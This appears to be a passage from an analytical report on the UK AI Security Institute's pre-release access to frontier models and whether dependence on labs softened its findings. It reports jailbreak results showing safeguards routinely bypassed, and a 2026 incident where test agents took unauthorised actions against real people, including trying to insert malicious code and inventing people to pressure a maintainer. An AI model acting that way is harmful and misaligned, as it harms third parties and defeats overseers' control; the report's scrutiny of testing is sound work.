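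Ten failures in a row prove little about whether a model can do a task. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row more than 5% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, the testers could not rule out a success rate that high.

How worrying a 2% success rate is depends on whether the person misusing the model can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in worked, so a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts is almost as useful to them as one that always succeeds, only slower and more expensive. A novice who asks for a laboratory procedure and gets 49 wrong answers and one right one may not know which to follow.

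Time limits have the same effect as limits on queries. If each attempt takes three hours and the company lets testers run five at once, 200 attempts at one task take five days. A set of 50 such tasks would take 250 days, far longer than any company is likely to delay a release. If the company allows 100 attempts at once, the whole set takes less than two weeks. A company could therefore agree to every test the Institute proposed and still make it unlikely that the testers would find a rare ability, by setting an ordinary-looking limit on usage.

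The Institute has published results based on ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the Institute's report that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are enough to detect an ability of that size, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But a model that could complete the second attack only 2% of the time would probably fail all ten attempts and be recorded as unable to do it.

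Working with the security company Irregular, the Institute found in 2026 that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers let them process more text in each attempt. It also found that raising the usual computing limits changes how capable a model appears and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

Extra attempts don't make up for unskilled testers, since a model with poor instructions or the wrong tools may fail every time.

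Limits on testing time and queries restrict what the tests can find, but the company does not necessarily set them. Computing costs money, and the Institute chooses how to spend its own budget. It has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. To show that a lab controlled the outcome, a critic would need to know what limits the access agreements set and whether the Institute had asked for more time or queries. Clifford told MPs that the agreements were "very complex documents" but gave no figures for time or queries.

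### The memoranda of 2025 and 2026

The government later signed public memoranda with all three labs, and Microsoft announced an agreement with the Institute. Each memorandum has "AI opportunities" in its title and is mostly about subjects other than testing, which takes up about a paragraph.

The earliest of these agreements was the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Kyle and Dario Amodei signed on 13 February 2025, about when Kyle renamed the Institute. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, and Demis Hassabis signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) that December. Microsoft's agreement is known from the company's announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center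 for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which also covers a similar agreement with the Institute's American counterpart.

| Company and date | Testing | Binding? | Other aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Continue research with the Institute on capabilities and security risks | No | AI tools for public services, support for start-ups, scientific research, secure supply chains |
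| OpenAI, July 2025 | "May include" a larger partnership with the Institute and a programme for sharing technical information | No | AI in government and business, including justice, defence and education; possible investment in infrastructure |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for the Institute | No; lasts 36 months | A possible "Gemini for Government", a version of Gemini for England's national curriculum, AI tools for scientists |
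| Microsoft, May 2026 | Joint work to test its frontier models and assess safeguards | Not stated in the announcement | Research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations; no sales or investment aims in the announcement |

Of the three memoranda, only Google DeepMind's mentions giving the Institute access to models. Its phrase, "priority technical access", is close to Sunak's wording two and a half years earlier. None of the three mentions testing before release, and neither does Microsoft's announcement, although ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* described the arrangement as pre-deployment testing by both governments. As with the Bletchley statement, readers of the coverage would have thought the company had promised more than it had put in writing.

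Each memorandum is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so the labs could have signed stricter contracts with the Institute that remain private. Google DeepMind has a second, more detailed arrangement. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, announced a research memorandum under which the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas. They also wrote that the Institute had been testing the company's most capable models since November 2023. But the Institute, in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations".

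The commercial aims matter more to the capture argument than the vague wording on testing. Sunak's June 2023 promise concerned research and safety. By 2025 the department responsible for testing the labs' models was also exploring how to use their products across government, and hoping the labs would invest in Britain. In its press release on the Google DeepMind memorandum, the UK government (2025) boasted of £24.25 billion in private investment that a technology deal with the United States had helped to secure in a single month. Some of the commercial plans have gone ahead. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice for jobseekers. Anthropic describes the project as building on its memorandum.

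Buying from a company whose models the Institute is testing gives ministers a reason to avoid a public quarrel with it. It also gives them some leverage, because they can stop buying. Of the three memoranda, only Google DeepMind's has a clause on conflicts of interest, and that clause covers only future purchasing. It promises that taking part won't help or harm the company when it competes for contracts. None of the three contains a promise that buying a company's products won't affect how officials test them, though one would have been easy to add.

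### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

These arrangements all concern models that a company has decided to show to officials. A company can also discover something important while testing a model that nobody outside it has seen. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

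The labs said they had reported the findings to the US government "promptly" and then consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public can't check how prompt they were. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the labs and the Trump administration coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The labs thus decided which government to tell and when, and then shared control of the public announcement with it. Secrecy about the methods is easy to defend, since publishing them could help attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems.

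Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, but would not identify the algorithms. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were not public were "for NSA", the American signals intelligence agency.

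## Reported failures to give access

Three months after the Bletchley summit, Hogarth (2024) wrote in the Institute's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that it had started "pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". Hogarth did not name the models or the companies.

In April 2024 the news outlet Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not letting the Institute see their unreleased models. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and a report by a committee of MPs repeated the story.

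### What the reports of spring 2024 establish

According to the Center for AI Safety, only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the Institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) reports the same article more cautiously, saying that Google DeepMind had allowed tests of Gemini before release, while the other three "had yet to grant access to as-yet unreleased models".

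These are different accusations. The newsletter accuses the companies of having already released models that the Institute had no chance to test. The committee's wording means only that they had not yet handed over their next models. The newsletter gives an example for Anthropic, which released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without leaving the Institute time to test it. It gives no example for OpenAI or Meta.

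The two documents don't corroborate each other either, since both rely on Politico. The MPs wrote "if accurate" and "if true", so they apparently had no better information. But two of the companies commented on the record, and neither is quoted as denying the story. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. Companies that had just given the Institute their models probably wouldn't have said these things. The claim is therefore fairly well supported for Anthropic and Meta, and less so for OpenAI.

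Hogarth's February announcement could still be true despite Politico's report. The AI Security Institute could have been testing Google DeepMind's models, and since nine companies had joined the Bletchley talks, a second company could have been one outside the three that Politico named. In May, the Institute mentioned only one model when it reported running its tests "on a frontier model before it was deployed". It also reported "real engagement from the leading companies in the field", which could include companies that were still negotiating and had handed over nothing.

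These statements best fit the interpretation that by May 2024 the Institute had tested one unreleased model, or very few, and was negotiating for the rest. They don't suggest that it routinely tested the leading labs' models before release, though ministers did little to discourage that impression. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records that on 17 April Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, asked Donelan whether the Institute had seen the models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied that the Institute was the first in the world to be doing testing before and after deployment, an answer that would have been accurate even if it had tested only one model. She declined to say which models, citing commercial sensitivity.

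Access improved later that year. The AI Security Institute reported "several pre-deployment tests". In October, about six months after Anthropic's Jack Clark called such testing very difficult, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, described the test in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In December the two institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

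### Had the companies promised anything?

Whether the labs broke their word in early 2024 depends on what they had promised. The Bletchley testing statement did not commit the labs to giving anyone access, but British officials repeatedly described such a commitment. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Donelan told the committee in December 2023 that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". Hogarth wrote that nine companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release.

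Other accounts of the commitment differ. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, dates it to before the summit and attributes it to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Greg Clark went further than Hogarth, saying in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press notice *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that developers had agreed to "submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had moved to wording much closer to the Bletchley text, writing that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations".

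In the discussion published with the Center for AI Safety newsletter, one commenter suspected that the commitment had been exaggerated as it was repeated. Another thought it referred only to the summit session on testing, which was "devoid of specific commitments". A defender of the newsletter replied that Sunak's speech and the government's press release made some verbal agreement likely, and that the labs had not disputed it when journalists asked. The defender thought the labs had violated the spirit of the agreement, but conceded that it would be incorrect to accuse them of breaking specific commitments "released in writing". The newsletter's opening paragraph was changed to describe the evidence more clearly.

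The labs did not publicly contradict the prime minister, but their silence is limited evidence that they had promised access. A company that believed it had promised nothing would still have had good reason to avoid a public dispute with him while negotiating with his officials.

The accusation is stronger against Anthropic and OpenAI than against Meta, because Sunak named those two companies in June 2023 when he announced the promise of "early or priority access". Meta was not part of that announcement, so the case against it rests only on the Bletchley summit. If Anthropic released Claude 3 with no time for British tests, it did not give early access, though it could have answered that the promise was for early "or priority" access.

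In November 2023, the vagueness let ministers announce an agreement and let the companies support it without giving anything up. It became a problem a few months later, when the Institute wanted access to a particular model and had no published text to cite.

### The companies' reasons

Jack Clark's practical objection is plausible. Developers often change a model until shortly before release, so outside testers may spend their time on a version that is never released. Government testers also need secure systems and an agreement on who sees what. But Google DeepMind had reportedly given pre-release access by April 2024, so these problems could be overcome.

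Other people at the labs worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to their releases, according to the Center for AI Safety. Both risks are real, and they fall on the company that cooperates, while most of the benefit goes to the public and some to rivals that release sooner. The Center concluded in its newsletter that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. The labs' cooperation later in 2024 suggests that this conclusion was too sweeping, though it describes the incentive fairly.

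Meta objected on grounds of jurisdiction. According to the newsletter, the US government had agreed to cooperate with Britain on testing, but an agreement between governments doesn't bind companies. The Bletchley statement had also given each government a role in testing models developed in its own country, so Meta's position was arguably closer to the text than the British government's. But Meta's argument was poor on the merits, because it published the weights of its main models, which made testing before release especially important.

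A model can also go untested because the Institute didn't ask for it. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted that the Institute chose models by estimated risk, using evidence such as the computing power used in training and how widely the company would make the model available. These criteria don't convincingly explain why the Institute passed over Claude 3, though they would explain passing over a minor model.

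### What MPs asked for and what they got

The committee published its report on 28 May 2024, five weeks before a general election. It wanted the next government to list the models that the Institute had tested before release, describe the tests and summarise the findings. It also wanted to know whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to do so. It asked the government to identify the models that the Institute had been unable to access, name any developer that had refused access, and give the developer's justification.

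The MPs' report said that a refusal to give access "would represent a contravention of the reported agreement" at Bletchley, but their press notice dropped the word "reported" and treated the agreement as fact. For its article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether the Institute had tested all the models that the companies had agreed to provide, and got no response.

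The new Labour government replied on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2025). Two law firms summarised the reply. According to Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, ministers wrote that the Institute was working with multiple developers, but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. Wiggin's *Governance of AI* adds that work was continuing on "securing access agreements" for tests before and after deployment. Neither summary mentions a list of models or a company that had refused access.

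Fourteen months after Sunak's "landmark agreement", the government was still trying to secure agreements with developers. Ministers promised a law to put the Institute on a statutory footing, but its stated purpose was to strengthen the Institute's role in leading voluntary collaboration. Such a law could have made the Institute harder to abolish without requiring developers to give it access to their models.

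### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2024 Google DeepMind had the best reported record of the big developers for giving access. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins", but published no detailed information on safety tests. Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model. In a statement, a Google spokesperson did not address the question, although Google had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

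TIME later reported that Google published a model card, the document in which it usually describes safety tests, 22 days after the release, but that the section on safety was brief. Google published a 17-page document on specific evaluations on 28 April. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories demanded that Google define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with dates.

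Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Institute only after the model's release on 25 March. This is the best-documented case of late access, because the company confirmed it. A Google DeepMind spokesperson also said that "as part of our development process" the company's models underwent rigorous checks, including by the Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would take this to mean that the Institute had tested the model during development. Readers can't tell from some of the standard assurances whether testing came before release. For example, Google DeepMind's claim later in 2025 that the Institute had been testing its most capable models since November 2023 can be entirely accurate even if some of those tests came after release.

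It is less clear that Google broke a commitment. According to TIME, Google and others pledged at the Seoul summit to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. On that description, Google did not have to give the Institute the model before release, but it did have to report on the testing, which it took five months to do.

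Google said in its defence that the March version was "experimental" and that it would publish a full model card with the production launch. Within days, however, it had given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. The parliamentarians were right to press for a definition of deployment, because a company that can decide when a model counts as deployed can also decide when pre-deployment testing ends, and the public may already be using the model by then.

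Parliamentarians learned this from a company's statement to an American magazine. Since the spring, the Institute must have known when it had received the model.

### "A running commentary"

In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered a question about making pre-release testing compulsory. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that he described the Institute's testing, before and after deployment, as voluntary collaboration, and said it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. He didn't say how many of those it had tested before release.

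A more precise question on 2 January 2026, based on the premise that Google DeepMind had let the Institute test Gemini 3 before deployment, was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their most recent frontier models. In the answer, from Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan wrote that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities. He neither confirmed nor denied the premise about Gemini 3.

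The January question concerned models that were already public, so it is hard to see what a competitor would have gained from the answer. Commercial sensitivity is a good reason not to discuss an unannounced model, because a rival could learn that it exists and roughly when it will appear. For the January question, security is a slightly better reason than commercial sensitivity, because a list of untested models might interest an attacker.

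The government also makes exceptions to its rule against discussing pre-release access. In September 2026, when journalists asked about a model that the Institute had not received, the Cabinet Office volunteered that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "before public release" a week earlier, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Officials can evidently talk about pre-release access when the news is good, so the rule mainly protects companies that gave no access and saves the government from having to admit that it received none.

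### The cases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety tests. The Institute released its findings six days after the announcement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that over the summer the Institute also tested a successor, Mythos 5, with the safeguards against hacking switched off.

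Access then stopped when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to the Institute. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) relays a Financial Times report that only American vetting organisations received the model. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) describes concern in Whitehall and inside the Institute.

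Both Jones and IT Pro say this was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out. That is wrong if Claude 3 was released in March 2024 without the Institute testing it. Either the Politico story was wrong about Claude 3, or the 2026 journalists had forgotten it. The second seems more likely, given Jack Clark's comment at the time.

On the same day, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public under the name Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026). The Institute could therefore have tested Fable 5.1 as a customer from 1 September, though only with those safeguards in place. Anthropic had also made time for at least one outside tester, the American research group METR.

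Nobody has confirmed the reason. One possibility is punishment. On 4 August the Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during a test, and four weeks later it lost access to the next version. Loss of access after an unflattering report is just what the capture argument predicts. But at least two other explanations fit the same dates:

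- American restrictions. In June the US government had temporarily stopped foreigners from using Mythos 5. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access.
- Caution after the incident. Ticong reports that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its containment and monitoring.

Neither explanation is fully satisfying. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet the Institute still got to test it. A pause in cyber tests would not explain why the Institute couldn't run its other tests. The only evidence for punishment, though, is the timing, and later events count against it. On 23 October Anthropic published its own investigation of the August incident alongside an independent report hosted on the Institute's website, which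 it would be unlikely to do if it had broken off relations.

The evidence for the American explanation became stronger within weeks. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These were the models that the White House asked both companies to withhold pending American review. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

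If so, the policy had exceptions. The Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. American reviewers may have finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it too, or the official may have been describing a new policy as an old one.

The White House dropped its request in October. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports Narayan's assurance that pre-release access would continue. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that British ministers were also preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation.

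### The record, model by model

The table lists models for which someone has made a public statement about the Institute's access, and some recent models for which its access is unknown.

| Model | Release | Access before release? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (version not named) | Early 2024 | Reportedly yes | House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, relaying Politico |
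| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Reportedly no | Center for AI Safety, relaying Politico |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Yes | NIST |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | The British and American institutes' joint report |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | No, only afterwards | Google, in TIME |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Yes, according to a parliamentary question; the minister did not confirm it | Parallel Parliament |
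| Latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models in January 2026 | Various | Minister declined to say | Parallel Parliament |
| Mythos (first version) | April 2026, restricted | Access for safety tests; exact date unknown | The Star |
| Mythos 5 | By June 2026, restricted | Unknown; the Institute had tested it by August | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026, restricted | No | Jones, relaying the Financial Times |
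| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes | Cabinet Office, in IT Pro |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly no, at the White House's request | Kelly, citing Politico |
| Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | By November 2026 | Unknown | No one identified |

A refusal rate calculated from this table would be misleading. Most of the models that the Institute has tested are missing, because the government has not named them or said when the tests took place. The public cases are also not a fair sample, because governments and companies announce successful tests and journalists look for refusals, but none of them is interested in an uneventful test of a middling model.

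### Who controlled the terms

There is good evidence on timing for the capture argument's second step, control of terms. Google chose to give the government access to Gemini 2.5 Pro after release, and Anthropic seems to have had no British tests of Claude 3 at all. Neither company suffered any penalty beyond bad publicity. Google DeepMind signed a new memorandum with the government less than four months after the parliamentarians' letter.

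The evidence on what the Institute may test is mixed. It was clearly excluded from testing Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic and the US government may each have contributed to that, and the public can't tell how much. However, Anthropic gave the Institute the first Mythos when no other foreign government body had it, and let it test Mythos 5 without the usual protections against hacking. No lab is known to have offered access in return for a favour or threatened to end it over a report, though this is less reassuring because the access agreements are private.

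The government's silence is more troubling. Ministers decided not to name companies that had refused access, and there is no sign that a lab told them to. But they repeatedly cited commercial sensitivity, which is the companies' interest, even for models already on sale. Unlike an ordinary regulator, the Institute could not compel a company to cooperate, so publishing a refusal could have put access to the next model at risk. Even officials who disagreed with the labs about everything would have had this reason to keep quiet, so the silence is evidence of dependence but not of *cognitive* capture.

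The events of autumn 2026 also suggest that the labs were not fully in control. Reports describe the White House's intervention as a request, and none mentions a legal order. It conflicted with requests Britain had been making since June 2023, and the companies reportedly did as the White House asked.

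## Whether dependence softened the test results

Ministers protected companies by not naming those that had refused access. If dependence also influenced the tests, the Institute's published findings should be milder than its evidence warranted, or embarrassing findings should be missing.

When the Institute reports that a company's safeguards fail or that its model deceived people, the company looks bad, so these results are more useful for checking whether dependence softened the tests. A high score for hacking is harder to interpret because it is both a public warning about the model and an advertisement for its capabilities. Officials who wanted to please a lab therefore wouldn't necessarily give it low scores for dangerous abilities.

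### The first results, May 2024

The Institute (AISI) published its first results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), just before the Seoul summit. Staff had tested five publicly available language models. Most of the models roughly matched people with PhDs on more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions. The best models solved over half of the hacking puzzles written for high-school students but made little progress on university-level ones. Two models, working unsupervised, completed 20–40% of software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour. No model completed the longest tasks, some of which would take an expert more than four hours.

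The companies' worst results were on safeguards, which the Institute reported for four of the models. Under simple attacks, each of the four answered almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. One model answered up to 28% of the Institute's own harmful questions without any attack.

Readers could not tell whose model that was, because the Institute identified the five models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that it was also unclear whether these were the latest versions. The Institute did not need special access for these tests, since the models were on sale and the attacks used only the ordinary programming interface, but it may have worried about its access to the next models. It may also have reasoned that naming the model with the weakest safeguards would tell malicious people which one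 to use. That would be a good reason to hide the names in the safeguard results, but it doesn't explain why the Institute also hid which models had struggled with software tasks.

The same month, Hogarth confirmed that the AI Security Institute had tested a model before its release, and promised in the Institute's progress report to share more about such testing "in due course". The Institute's blog archive has no post on the results of that test.

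### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first report on a named model covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out in November 2024, four weeks after the model's release. The British and American institutes had run separate tests of hacking, biology, software and AI development, and safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had worked during "a limited period of access", without saying how many days. They warned that users with more time would probably get better performance from the model and find more ways around its safeguards. They had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person, so the scores might understate what the model could do.

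Sonnet solved 36% of the Institute's "apprentice" level hacking tasks, compared with 29% for the best of the older models tested alongside it. The whole set contained only 47 tasks, so the gap is three tasks at most.

The findings on safeguards were blunt. According to NIST's summary, the American team got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases, and the British team found that people could do so routinely. Both teams added that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. That was true, and it also made the finding less embarrassing for Anthropic. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, still thought the report revealed "significant shortcomings".

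Anthropic saw the findings before it released the model, and there is no public sign that it changed or delayed the release because of them. A delay might have protected few people, since rival systems already on sale had similar weaknesses. But the two governments that had told Anthropic its safeguards didn't reliably work had no power to delay the release.

The report on o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), followed in December, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI, too, had seen the findings before publication. This time the institutes did not test safeguards, because OpenAI had given them an early version without all the protections planned for the public one, and testing it would have revealed little about the finished product. OpenAI therefore avoided a published verdict like the one on Sonnet, though not necessarily on purpose, since an early version gives testers more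 time before the release and missing safeguards make it easier to measure what a model can do.

The early version of o1 also had trouble using software tools. The testers adapted their set-up to help it and warned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

The two published accounts of o1 differ on one result. In the full report, o1 solved 46% of the Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, the same as the best comparison model. US AISI and UK AISI's shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), gives o1's figure as 36%, ten points behind that model. The lower figure makes o1 look less capable, but it was probably a mistake and not an attempt to play down the danger, because the same summary prominently reports the American finding that o1 had solved three cryptography challenges that defeated every other model tested.

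The Institute withheld its biology findings on both models "at this time", without giving a reason. It had published biology scores in May 2024, identifying the models only by colour, and it did so again in 2025 without naming models. So it was willing to publish biology scores and to name models, but not together in these reports. Security could explain this, because a ranking of named models by their knowledge of dangerous biology would help people who want to cause harm. The American team did publish biology results for both models, but it used a public set of questions about laboratory research, which revealed less.

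### More than 30 models and no names

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) combined two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and half by 2025. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. On the Institute's biology questions, they went from matching experts with PhDs to beating them by up to 60%.

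The Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Some safeguards had improved a great deal. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past those of one leading system, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Basic attacks that anyone could find still worked on other systems. The Institute attributed the difference mainly to how much effort and money companies had put into their defences, and found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

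These findings are severe for the industry, but they don't embarrass any particular company. The Institute wrote in the appendix, "We do not label specific models or companies". It knew which systems were vulnerable to basic attacks, and a bank or hospital choosing between them would want that information.

Elsewhere in the report, the Institute did name OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies whose new protections had made misuse harder, but it did not name the companies responsible for the failures. It also named Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a passage about users' distress during a service outage. That passage drew on public Reddit posts, so the Institute needed nothing from the company to write it.

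Withholding the models' names looks like tact towards companies whose cooperation the Institute needed. Security could also explain it, because naming a system with weak safeguards could help attackers until the company fixes it. But that doesn't justify keeping a model anonymous after the company has fixed its flaws or withdrawn it. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* reports another reason for secrecy, that companies could game the tests if they knew the details. This is a reason to hide the test questions but not the models' names.

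### The named evaluations of 2026

In November 2025 the Institute published tests of whether three named Claude models behaved as intended. From April 2026 it also regularly named the models in its hacking tests.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the Institute thought would take a person 20 hours. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the Institute said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

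This was useful publicity for Anthropic, which was restricting Mythos because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that the Institute's analysis backed up the company's claims. Epoch AI, a research group, noted in its review of the public evidence that sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The Institute doesn't look like it was helping Anthropic to exaggerate, because it drew attention to the missing defenders and the failed simulation. Within weeks, it also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks.

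An incident in July 2026, which the Institute reported the next month, is a better test because the findings were unwelcome to two labs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which models had internet access and the companies' filters against hacking were off. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the Institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

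The Institute named both companies and reported "potentially deceptive behaviours" more severe than it had anticipated. It stressed that customers could not buy the models in this configuration, which helped the companies. But it also admitted that it had set up some of the tasks wrongly, had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened, and had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It planned an outside review by METR. A body mainly concerned with keeping the labs happy would probably have written a vaguer report, or blamed only itself.

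On 28 September the Institute published another unwelcome finding, that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had released Astra 25 days earlier, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Institute had tested Astra before its release, but it is unclear whether the Institute had this result by then.

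The Institute now also names models it can test without permission. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models with downloadable weights, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its hacking tests, at least, it no longer anonymises the companies it depends on.

The Institute presents the omissions in these publications as its own decisions. The access agreements are private, so outsiders can't rule out that companies influenced them.

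| Publication | Companies named with their results? | Did companies see findings first? | Main gaps | Known effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First results, May 2024 | No | Yes, each on its own model | Model names; some of the results | None; models already public |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | Yes, before release | British biology findings | None |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes | Yes, before release | British biology findings; no safeguard tests | None |
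| *Trends Report*, December 2025 | No | Not stated | Model names; details of high-risk tests | None |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Not stated | Covers hacking only | None |
| Incident report, August 2026 | Yes | Not stated | How likely such behaviour is elsewhere | None; Anthropic paused some outside tests |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Not stated | Whether the finding predates the release | None |

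OpenAI delayed public access to Astra, but Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, attributes the delay to the company's own classification of the model as a critical cybersecurity risk. According to Ticong, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Nobody has shown that the Institute's report caused this improvement.

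### Criticism of testing without powers

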